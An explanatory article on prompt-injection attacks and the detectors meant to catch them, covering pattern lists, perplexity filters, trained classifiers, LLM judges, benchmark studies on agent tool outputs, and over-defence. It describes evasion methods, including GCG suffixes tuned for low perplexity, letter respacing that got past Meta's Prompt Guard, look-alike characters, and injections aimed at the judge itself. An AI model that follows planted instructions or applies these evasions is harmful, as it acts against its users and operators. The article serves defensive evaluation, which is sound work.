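# Prompt-injection detectors that read text, and why adaptive attackers get past them

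## Prompt injection and the checks that read text for it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, an AI system that generates text by continuing the text it receives. An attacker places text in a web page, email, calendar entry or database record. When the model reads it during an ordinary task, the text makes the model do something its user or operator never asked for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, with an AI system in place of the person who opens the scam email. The attacker is a third party, whereas in a jailbreak the user writes the prompt and wants the model to break its developer's rules. Researchers often try the same defences on both problems, and much of the early evidence about detectors comes from jailbreaks.

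Suppose a developer instructs an email assistant to summarise each message in two sentences. A florist's order confirmation ends with an instruction for any AI reading it to add a pancake recipe, and the user gets two sentences about tulips followed by a recipe. This is a harmless prompt injection. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a more worrying version, in which the email agent can also send mail and an incoming message gets it to send spam without the user's approval.

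Jon Cefalu privately reported the weakness now called prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, according to *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022). Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly that September by getting GPT-3 to return a taunt instead of the translation its prompt asked for. A day later, Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

### One string for instructions and data

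Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. A vulnerable website builds its command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, so a visitor who types SQL there can get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database engine treats the username as a value whatever characters it contains.

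Language-model applications also paste instructions and data together. Jacob and colleagues call the developer's prompt *p* and the incoming data *d*. The model typically receives *p‖d*, the prompt followed by the data, sometimes with a few marker characters between them. The florist's last line is therefore in the same string as the developer's instruction. Developers train models to give such lines less weight, but nothing in the string forces a model to do so.

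In 2022, Willison hoped for an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. Most model providers now offer a separate "system prompt" for the operator's instructions, but Willison wrote in an August 2024 update to *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that it has not proved fully reliable against instructions in the rest of the text.

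In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads security staff to expect the same kind of cure. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. He gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model behind a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it. He argues that detecting injections, training models to favour the operator's instructions and marking which text is data all try to impose a distinction on a technology that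 does not have one.

He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He would rather designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and so focus mainly on limiting what the system can do. He argues from how the models work and gives no figure for how often any particular check fails. His view does not seem to be a fringe one, though. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, which covers tests on 2026 models, still reports that the prevailing belief among security researchers is that nobody can prevent prompt injection.

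Detectors remain popular anyway, for practical reasons. An injection detector is a separate program or model that reads a text and decides whether it contains an injection. Only text it judges harmless goes on to the main model. As Jacob and colleagues point out, this requires no retraining of the main model, so a developer can add a detector to an existing product. The company that provides the model can also run one on all users' traffic. OpenAI lists automatic scanning for injections as one of several defenses, alongside model training, sandboxing and asking the user to confirm important actions.

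### Four ways to judge a text

The simplest check searches text for a list of forbidden phrases, such as wording that tells a model to disregard what came before, and flags any text that contains one. It usually uses regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for small variations. Willison's *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (16 September 2022) mentions such rules four days after he named the problem. The lists are fast, and Munirathinam's *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) credits them with high precision on known wording. They miss paraphrases and attacks in other languages. David C advises wariness of the whole approach because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. Some tools also store past attacks in numerical form and flag any text that lies close to one of them, which helps with close variants of known attacks but does little against new ones.

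Pattern lists also flag harmless text. Willison recalls web forums in the 2000s that deleted anything resembling an HTML tag, so their members couldn't discuss HTML. Similarly, an assistant that filters injection phrases will refuse to translate an article about prompt injection.

A perplexity filter needs no list. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and it flags text that is too surprising. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard definition:

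$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ after reading all the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as if there were twenty equally likely tokens at each step. In a short text, one odd token can change the perplexity a lot. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of "This film is good" under GPT-2, a small older model, as 136.60. Adding a second *d* to the end of "good" raises it to 1044.97, while changing "good" to "bad", which reverses the meaning, raises it only to 237.38.

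Perplexity became a candidate defence because of one family of attacks. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that makes jailbreaks by appending a string of tokens to a forbidden request. Over hundreds of rounds, it swaps those tokens for others that make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't favour readable text, so it produces a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, each improbable given the text before it. In August 2023 Alon and Kamfonas proposed detecting such strings by their high perplexity. They generated 1,407 of them and measured the perplexity of each with GPT-2. Nearly 90 percent scored above 1,000, and all those they counted as real attacks scored above 200.

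The same study also measured 79 jailbreaks that people had written by hand. These scored like ordinary prose, because each word is about as predictable as in any other paragraph. A classifier that combined perplexity with text length flagged 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set and none of the 23 human-written ones. Prompt injections show the same pattern. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter on the emails that an assistant retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against an attack method that produces unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that produces readable sentences, since a polite request to forward a file has the same perplexity whether or not an attacker planted it.

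The filter can also flag harmless text. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for programming code, mathematics, misspelt English, languages other than English and very short phrases, and some regular prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested one filter that scores the whole text and another that scores it in windows of ten tokens, so that a long stretch of normal prose cannot hide a short jumble. Averaged over five models, the two filters wrongly stopped about 6 and 9 percent of ordinary instructions, respectively. They thought this was too many for a filter that simply discards what it flags.

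A trained classifier learns from examples. Its developer collects texts, labels each as harmless or injected, and adjusts a small language model until its output matches the labels. The classifier then splits each new text into tokens, turns the tokens into numbers, and passes these through its layers to produce a single score, say between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, it flags the text. On 17 September 2022, Willison listed first-pass classification of incoming text among common proposals and argued against it. Developers released such classifiers in 2023, including the one described in ProtectAI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* (2023), which has 184 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects.

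deepset's *How to Prevent Prompt Injections* shows how such a thing comes about. The company, which makes tools for language-model applications, gathered 662 prompts, 263 of them injections, and trained a classifier on part of the set. Its first versions failed when somebody put a legitimate prompt and an injection together in one text, and switching the language was another known way round such checks. The developers added translations and combined prompts to the training data, and the finished model got 99.1 percent of the held-out test prompts right, with a single error. One error at 99.1 percent means a test set of a little over a hundred prompts, all from the same collection as the training data. deepset itself calls the model an additional layer of security and no complete solution, and warns that it suits only the type of legitimate prompts it was trained on.

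The fourth check is an LLM judge, a general language model asked in plain words whether a text is safe to pass on. People were suggesting this within a day of Goodside's demonstration. *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2022) describes an early tested version, dated 6 December 2022, in which ChatGPT was told to play a suspicious safety engineer and answer yes or no to whether each prompt should go through. It rejected disguised requests about burglary, tax fraud and drug-making, and allowed a question about the time. The test covered only a handful of attacks, which were jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. A judge needs no training examples and can respond to what a text asks for, while a pattern list responds only to the phrases in it. A judge is also slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier.

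A detector that is itself a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection because the attacker's text is part of its prompt. In September 2022, Willison reprinted a demonstration by Marco Buono in which a single text addressed first the translator and then the detector, and the detector reported that nothing had happened. Armstrong and Gorman estimated a 95 percent chance that someone would break their exact setup within a week, and readers posted prompts in the comments that got past it.

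Products often combine these checks. In May 2023, LangChain's *Rebuff* presented an open-source tool of the same name that used hand-written filters, an LLM judge and a store of past attacks. Three years later, Munirathinam reviewed the widely used open-source detectors and found that they still relied on patterns, trained classifiers and stores of known attacks.

### Counting what a detector catches

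Suppose the email assistant's developer adds a detector and tests it, with the following invented results. The last column counts the cases in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted.

| Texts | Number | Flagged | Passed | Attack worked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless emails | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | – |
| Known injections | 200 | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| The same injections, rewritten to get past this detector | 200 | 60 | 140 | 50 |

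The detection rate is the share of injected texts that the detector flags, here 180 of 200 known injections, or 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. Both rates depend on the threshold. If the developer raises it, the detector might flag only 10 of the harmless emails (0.1 percent) but also only 130 of the known injections (65 percent). A detection rate means very little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100 percent.

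A false-positive rate of 1 percent is usually too high, because injections are rare. If one email in 10,000 carries an injection, then out of a million emails the detector in the table catches 90 of the 100 injections but also stops about 10,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At the higher threshold, it catches 65 injections and stops about 1,000 harmless messages. Jacob and colleagues call this the base-rate problem, so they compare detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, where their own caught 65.3 percent of injections and a prominent earlier one caught 9.4 percent.

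Two more measures apply to the bottom row of the table. The evasion rate is the share of altered attacks that the detector wrongly passes, here 140 of 200, or 70 percent. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the protected system does what the attacker wanted, here 50 of 200, or 25 percent, compared with 8 of 200, or 4 percent, for the known injections. Ninety of the altered attacks got past the detector but failed, perhaps because the changes spoiled them or because the model ignored them. The evasion rate alone can therefore overstate the danger to the whole system, while the attack success rate doesn't separate the detector's effect from the model's own resistance.

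### What the attacker can see

The known injections in the table are a static attack set, a fixed list that somebody compiled without regard to the detector under test. The attacker in the bottom row is adaptive, and changes the attack in response to what he knows or observes of the defence. How well he can do this depends on his access, which comes in roughly four levels:

- He has the detector's weights, the numbers that make up the model. He can run it in private as often as he likes and calculate which changes of wording would lower the score. deepset and ProtectAI both published their classifiers on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, so against a product that uses one of these any attacker can have this level of access.
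- He sees the scores. He can send in variants and keep whichever changes bring the number down.
- He learns only the verdict, flagged or passed. He can still work by trial and error, but more slowly, and the failures may give him away. David C recommends watching for failed attempts for this reason.
- He sees nothing. He can still prepare his text against some other detector or model and hope that it carries over. GCG strings do carry over at times: Alon and Kamfonas note that strings built on a freely available model also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems.

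Security researchers call a test white-box when the attacker knows every part of the system, and gray-box when key parts, such as the model's weights, stay secret. Jain and colleagues argue that white-box robustness is too high a bar for many uses of language models, since companies keep their models and filters secret. They also argue that a defence is useful if it greatly increases the computing an attack needs, even if attackers can still break it. Their argument seems right for a secret filter, but it is less reassuring for detectors that anyone can download.

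"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" also tests its perplexity filters against a white-box attacker, who knows exactly how they work. The filters stopped nearly all the strings that GCG, an automated attack program, produced without adapting to them. The paper then adds low perplexity as a second goal for the program and varies its weight. At a weight of 0.1, almost all the strings passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20 percent passed the windowed filter, which checks the text in ten-token pieces. At higher weights, the strings stopped working as jailbreaks. Shortening the strings from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32 to 52 percent and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17 to 32 percent. The windowed filter therefore held up fairly well, but the paper attributes this to the weakness of the text-optimising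 programs then available, and a person who writes fluent attacks by hand doesn't need such a program.

Munirathinam got a very different result in 2026 with one of his own detectors, which compares a text with known attacks word by word and allows for synonyms. It flagged 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 once the attacker took the synonym table into account. This is a preliminary test by an independent researcher on very few texts. In a companion test, 20 attacks adapted to another of his detectors all got past it. His full set of detectors still caught all 20, but the attacks appear to have been aimed only at that one detector.

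Both the perplexity filters and the synonym detector had near-perfect scores before attackers adapted to them, and those scores did not predict which would keep working afterward. Only tests with adaptive attackers can show how well a detector's score on known attacks predicts its performance against attackers who adapt, and this may vary with the kind of check, the attacker's access and how much effort the attacker is willing to make.

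## Fifteen detectors tested on what an agent reads

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as an email search or a bank's transaction list, and reading what they return. A detector guarding an agent therefore receives mostly records, lists and short confirmations. The scores developers publish usually come from tests on prompts and documents, which look quite different. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on tool outputs to see whether such scores hold there too. The attacks came from existing collections, and nobody adapted them to the detectors.

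Anyone can download the fifteen models, though six require accepting a licence first. The oldest are small classifiers from 2023, including ProtectAI's. PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 date from 2025, and the newest models, such as Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and Sheltron, came out in 2026 for use with agents. Liu left out deepset's classifier because it flagged every harmless passage that Liu took from software projects' README files, even though it scored almost perfectly on deepset's own prompts.

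### Replaying the correct tool calls

A test like this needs outputs known to be either harmless or injected. Liu took them from two simulated environments for testing agents. AgentDojo has office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and it marks the places where an outsider could plant text, such as the description of a calendar event. τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Both include the sequence of tool calls that solves each task.

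Liu ran these calls in order, without a language model, and recorded what each tool returned. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks, all harmless because nobody had planted an attack yet. Liu then put one of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks into every place open to outsiders, ran the same calls again and compared each output with the clean version. The outputs that changed contained the attack, and Liu counted the rest as harmless.

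An earlier attempt searched the outputs for the attack's text. AgentDojo prints its records in YAML, a plain-text format that breaks long passages across lines, so the search never found one common attack and labelled every output containing it as harmless. Liu mentions this because searching is the obvious method, and the mistake makes a detector's correct alarms look like false ones.

τ-bench has no places for an attacker, so Liu added one. A marketplace seller could plausibly write the name of a product, and the attack goes at the end of that name. The 62 attack instructions come from InjecAgent, a collection by a different group of researchers.

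BIPIA, the third benchmark, is closer to what detector developers usually test on. It consists of emails, tables and answers to coding questions, with attack sentences inserted at the start, middle or end. It involves no tools or agent. BIPIA divides its attack sentences into training and test halves, and Liu's main results use only the test half.

For each detector and benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1 percent of the harmless texts, then counted the injections it caught.

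### Good on one benchmark, poor on the next

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors, with all figures in percent. The two columns on harmless outputs and blocked tasks use each detector's default threshold of 0.5. The last three columns use the threshold that gives 1 percent false positives.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
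|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. In 2025, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails and concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard effectively detects injections in outside content. A team that relied on this conclusion for an agent like AgentDojo's would have been misled. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1 percent of the AgentDojo injections but also flags 20 percent of the harmless outputs.

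An older test by Jacob and colleagues adds a fourth score for what seems to be the same model. They tested InjecGuard, which gave the same scores as PIGuard on every text Liu tried. It caught 20.4 percent of the injections in their benchmark at a 1 percent false-positive rate, the best result among the earlier detectors they compared. Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 12.8 percent at about the same false-positive rate, whereas Meta had reported 71 percent on its own data.

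Liu compares the rankings with Kendall's τ, a statistic that has nothing to do with τ-bench. It looks at every pair of detectors and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of detectors, *C* the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and *D* the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 53 pairs are in the same order and 52 in opposite orders, so τ is 0.01. It is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of the three values differs significantly from zero, but with only fifteen detectors the test could easily miss moderate agreement. Horizon-Labs did, however, come first on both agent benchmarks.

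Liu also tried two LLM judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw the user's request and the tool output, and had to say whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. They caught 57.4 and 55.3 percent of the injections on AgentDojo, 54.3 and 78.3 percent on τ-bench, and only 14.9 and 8.3 percent on BIPIA. The wording of the question may partly explain the low BIPIA scores, because all of AgentDojo's attacks aim at an action, such as sending money, while some of BIPIA's only change the answer, for instance by having the model write it in Base64. One judge caught 1 percent of the attacks that change the answer. Liu tried only one wording, so a better one might close some of the gap.

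Most detectors also missed most of BIPIA's attacks that ask for an unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93 percent of these and the first Prompt Guard caught 39 percent, but no other detector caught more than 20 percent.

All these detection rates are upper bounds. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts as the test, whereas a developer has to choose it beforehand. The attacks are also static, and Liu expects an attacker who targets a particular detector to get past it more often.

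The AgentDojo figures also depend on very few texts. The test's 585 harmless outputs are 195 outputs counted once for each of three attack templates, because an output counts as harmless only if the attack left it unchanged. One percent of 585 is fewer than six, so one or two distinct outputs determine the threshold. This probably matters most for detectors that give a few harmless outputs very high scores. The 8-billion-parameter judge caught 55.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 26.6 to 75.2. PIGuard's interval is only 0 to 4.4, so its poor result doesn't look like chance.

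Both environments are simulations with tidy, invented records, and real web pages and long documents are messier. On τ-bench, Liu chose both the attacks and where to plant them, and other detectors might do better if the attacks were planted elsewhere. Liu is the study's only author, used an AI assistant to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, and has published the code. No agent took part, so the figures don't show how many of the missed injections would have worked.

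### What the detectors learned from

PIGuard and Horizon-Labs are the only detectors whose developers publish enough about the training data for Liu to check it. PIGuard's training set contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA: whole emails, tables and coding answers, some containing attacks. They include 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31 percent of its clean emails.

None of the attacks from the test half are in PIGuard's training data, so PIGuard could not have memorised the ones it faced in the main test. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of text. Restricting the test to the unseen half lowered PIGuard's detection rate only from 97.9 to 95.1 percent. Splitting a collection this way is standard practice, but it mostly measures how well a detector handles attacks similar to those in its training data.

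A second overlap makes it possible to separate the effect of an attack's wording from that of the text around it. PIGuard's training set also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but in short prompts next to a generic task sentence, with no tool output around them. If PIGuard had learned to recognise the wording, it should have caught these 53 attacks more often than the other nine. It caught 52.1 percent of the outputs containing an attack from its training set and 55.8 percent of those containing one of the other nine. With so few attacks outside the training set, the small difference is probably due to chance, but there is no sign that training on an attack helped PIGuard catch it.

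Horizon-Labs, by contrast, has training data that includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five for exact copies of BIPIA's attacks, AgentDojo's templates and InjecAgent's instructions and found none, though this search would miss paraphrases. Horizon-Labs still did best on both agent benchmarks.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. This fits how training works, since a classifier can learn to use any feature that separates injected from harmless texts in the training set, including layout and length. If all the training injections are short prompts, the classifier isn't trained to find an instruction in the middle of a database record. If the harmless examples are all ordinary prose, it isn't trained to give a bare confirmation message a low score.

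Prismor's results fit this pattern too. Its developers used two datasets of injected prompts. Prismor catches most of AgentDojo's attacks, which address the model openly, much as a typed prompt would. It misses most of the InjecAgent attacks placed in product names and nearly all of the BIPIA attacks.

Two other detectors fit the general rule less well. Sheltron's developers say they trained it on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only 20.1 percent of the injections on AgentDojo. Meta's description of Prompt Guard 2 mentions no such training, yet both sizes caught more than half of the injections on each agent benchmark. Liu could not inspect the training data of either. The case for PIGuard seems strong. The general rule is plausible, but it rests mostly on comparisons between detectors that also differ in size, age and underlying model. Liu did not train the same model on each form of input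 to isolate the effect.

Input format can greatly affect the scores. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's false positives from 20.0 to 6.7 percent at the default threshold and hardly changed how many injections it caught. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. Labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results, instead of "other", cut its false positives from 85.6 to 4.4 percent. Developers can easily make such changes, but these don't fix a detector that handles the text poorly. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0 percent of the AgentDojo injections at 1 percent false positives.

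### False alarms over a whole task

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-line confirmation, which PIGuard gives the highest possible score, 1.00. If the system drops the confirmation or stops to ask a human, the task fails even though there was no attack. Liu therefore counts a task as blocked when a detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs. By this count, ProtectAI v2 at its default threshold would block 69.1 percent of the tasks on AgentDojo and 80.3 percent on τ-bench.

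The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate was much more consistent between the two agent benchmarks (Kendall's τ of 0.67) than their ranking by detection rate. False-positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of business emails, but 30.1 percent of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9 percent of τ-bench's. A developer can measure a detector's false-positive rate without any attacks by running it on the outputs that the agent's tools normally return.

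The base-rate problem affects agents too. Suppose Horizon-Labs screens 10,000 tool outputs, 10 of them injected, at the threshold where it caught 82.2 percent on AgentDojo. Precision is the share of alarms that are real:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bT}{bT+(1-b)F}$$

Here *b* is the share of outputs that are injected (0.001), *T* the detection rate (0.822) and *F* the false-positive rate (0.01). In 10,000 outputs, the detector catches about 8 of the 10 injections and flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless outputs, so about 8 percent of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent with no loss of detection.

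Shire and Kim (2026) report almost the same figure in *PIDS-Bench* for a detector they trained. 89.3 percent of the detector's alarms are real when one text in ten is an injection, but 7.0 percent are real when one text in a thousand is.

Horizon-Labs may have a false-positive rate below 1 percent in practice, since at its default threshold it flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs. But a detector with a true rate of 0.9 percent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them, and Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7 percent on τ-bench.

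Long tasks make false alarms worse. An agent that reads 20 outputs gives the detector 20 chances to stop it. If each harmless output has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

So the detector would interrupt about 18 percent of such tasks. In reality the alarms are not independent, because outputs from the same tool look alike. AgentDojo's tasks average about 3.5 outputs. PIGuard flags 29.5 percent of outputs, so independent alarms would block about 70 percent of tasks of that length, but it actually blocked 59.8 percent. Some of the gap may arise because tasks vary in length. If the alarms do cluster, fewer tasks fail overall, but a task that needs a tool whose outputs trigger the detector may fail every time.

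### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks. PIGuard's alarm about the password message is a different fault, since that message contains no such words. To address over-defence, PIGuard's developers compiled NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that deliberately include words that tend to set off detectors, such as "ignore", and trained PIGuard to cope with them.

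Shire and Kim's benchmark, published in September 2026, focuses on this problem. It has 35,000 prompts for training, tuning and ordinary testing, and five more sets for harder tests. They trained three detectors and tested four released ones without modifying them. Their main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which reaches 1 when a detector makes no errors.

Shire and Kim's best detector, a fine-tuned version of a small language model called DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. It flagged 31.4 percent of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they concern security, system prompts or instructions. It also flagged 48.1 percent of 600 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had written to resemble attacks.

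A higher threshold would not fix this. In the training run examined, about a third of these 1,472 harmless prompts scored above 0.9. Averaged over five training runs, the DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate on the public prompts could not go below 22.6 percent without F1 falling below 0.95.

Shire and Kim's simplest detector counts words and short phrases, so they could see which ones raise its score. These included "disregard", "system", "instructions" and "hidden". It gave 0.717 to a question about why a phrase telling a model to disregard its system prompt is risky, and 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists such attacks. The larger detectors may rely on similar cues, but Shire and Kim did not test this directly.

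Shire and Kim also tried to reduce false positives by retraining the DeBERTa detector with 419 harmless security prompts, similar in style to the 600 they had written for testing. False positives on the written set fell from 48.1 to 0.1 percent, but on the public prompts they barely changed, from 31.4 to 31.0 percent. The new examples helped only with similar texts. This comes close to the experiment missing from Liu's study, since it changes the training data and keeps the model the same, and the result supports Liu's explanation. Shire and Kim have not tried adding examples from public collections, which might work better.

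In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda reach a similar conclusion with smaller models and less data. They trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts and tested them on three sets from other sources. The first mixes harmful requests with ordinary instructions, so it tests for jailbreaks more than for injections. The second mixes injections with NotInject's harmless look-alikes. The third is a larger set of fairly conventional injections and harmless prompts from the company Qualifire.

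A different type of detector had the best overall score on each set: DeBERTa on the first, plain word counts on the second, and a combination of text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) and hand-written rules on the third. At a 1 percent false positive rate, DeBERTa caught 74.4 percent of attacks from the same sources as its training data, but 33.7, 35.2 and 9.8 percent on the three outside sets. The 35.2 percent figure varied a lot with the choice of training prompts.

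On the set with NotInject, over-defence cut the word-count model's detection rate from 23.2 percent to 1.1 percent at 1 percent false positives. The drop came when Akinrele and Gowda added signals for typical attack wording, such as phrases that override earlier instructions. The harmless prompts contained similar wording, so the signals raised their scores too, and the threshold had to go up to keep false positives at 1 percent.

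Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a toolkit for developers whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI v2. On the NotInject set, it caught none of the attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate and 0.3 percent of them at a 5 percent rate. On Qualifire's prompts, it caught 33.3 percent at a 5 percent false-positive rate, more than the two leading detectors they compared it with. ProtectAI v2 caught 85.8 percent of the attacks in Shire and Kim's ordinary test at its default threshold, but only 0.5 percent in Liu's test on AgentDojo.

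In all three studies, a detector's score on familiar text was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Their results for individual detectors differ more. In Liu's tests, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6 percent of harmless tool outputs at its default threshold. At the same default, Shire and Kim found that it flagged 15.2 percent of their harmless security-related prompts and caught only 36.9 percent of the attacks in their ordinary test. These results are compatible because Liu tested tool outputs, while Shire and Kim tested English prompts typed as single messages. Prompt Guard 2 might suit an agent that handles retail orders but be a poor choice for a help desk where people often ask about prompt injection.

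## Six guardrails against altered characters and words

An attacker can try to get past a detector by changing only how the attack is written. Meta's first Prompt Guard failed against a very simple change of this kind soon after its release in July 2024. Aman Priyanshu of Robust Intelligence, a security company now part of Cisco, took 450 attack prompts, put spaces between their letters and removed the punctuation. Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier*, which Robust Intelligence first published on 29 July 2024, reports that Prompt Guard flagged all 450 original prompts but only one of the altered ones.

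The 100 percent is less impressive than it looks because all 450 prompts were attacks, so the test could not measure how much harmless text the detector would also have flagged. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the first version caught only 21.2 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate on a private English test. It was probably flagging a good deal of harmless text at its default threshold, and it still missed the respaced attacks.

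Priyanshu found the weakness by comparing Prompt Guard with mDeBERTa, the Microsoft model that Meta had trained further to make it. Each token in such a model has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. He measured how far the extra training had moved the embedding of each token *t*:

$$\mathrm{MAE}(t)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|e_j(t)-e'_j(t)\right|$$

Here *d* is the length of the list, and *e* and *e′* are the embeddings before and after training. The embeddings of security-related words had changed noticeably, while those of single letters had hardly changed. Training changes an embedding mainly when its token appears in the training texts, so Meta's examples probably contained few attacks broken into letters. This explanation fits the result, but embeddings are only the detector's first layer, and Priyanshu did not retrain the detector to check.

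Meta acknowledged the problem and fixed it, according to Cisco. In April 2025, Meta released Prompt Guard 2. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a change meant to help the model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, resist inserted spaces and broken-up words. Meta also enlarged the training data, adding attacks from its own testing of earlier versions, and changed the training objective to penalise overconfident predictions on harmless prompts.

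Prompt Guard 2 also has a narrower task. The first version had a separate label for text that might make a model follow an instruction by accident. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this caused too many false alarms, because the detector has no information about what the user wants or what the application is for. The new version flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so it isn't designed to catch an injection in ordinary prose that doesn't mention them. Its detection rate on the private English test is 97.5 percent at 1 percent false positives. Meta credits the new training objective for the increase, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the repaired tokeniser.

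In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) found in June 2025 that even after the repair, Prompt Guard 2 splits some text differently from the models it protects, and that an attacker can use the difference to get injections past it. Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation page advises developers to move to the new version, but not all of them seem to have done so. In September 2026, the Hugging Face listing for the old model, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, showed about 4.5 million downloads over an unstated period.

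### Different pieces of the same text

A tokeniser represents text using a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. A common word such as "invoice" is usually one or two pieces. If somebody replaces its *o* with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, a human reader won't notice, but the computer stores a different character. The word no longer matches its vocabulary entry, so the tokeniser splits it into smaller fragments. A classifier that learned to recognise attacks from whole words has learned little about those fragments.

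The protected model has its own tokeniser, with another vocabulary and often another method. Some tokenisers consider the possible ways to split a text *x* and choose the one with the highest total probability:

$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s\in S(x)}\sum_{i}\log p(s_i)$$

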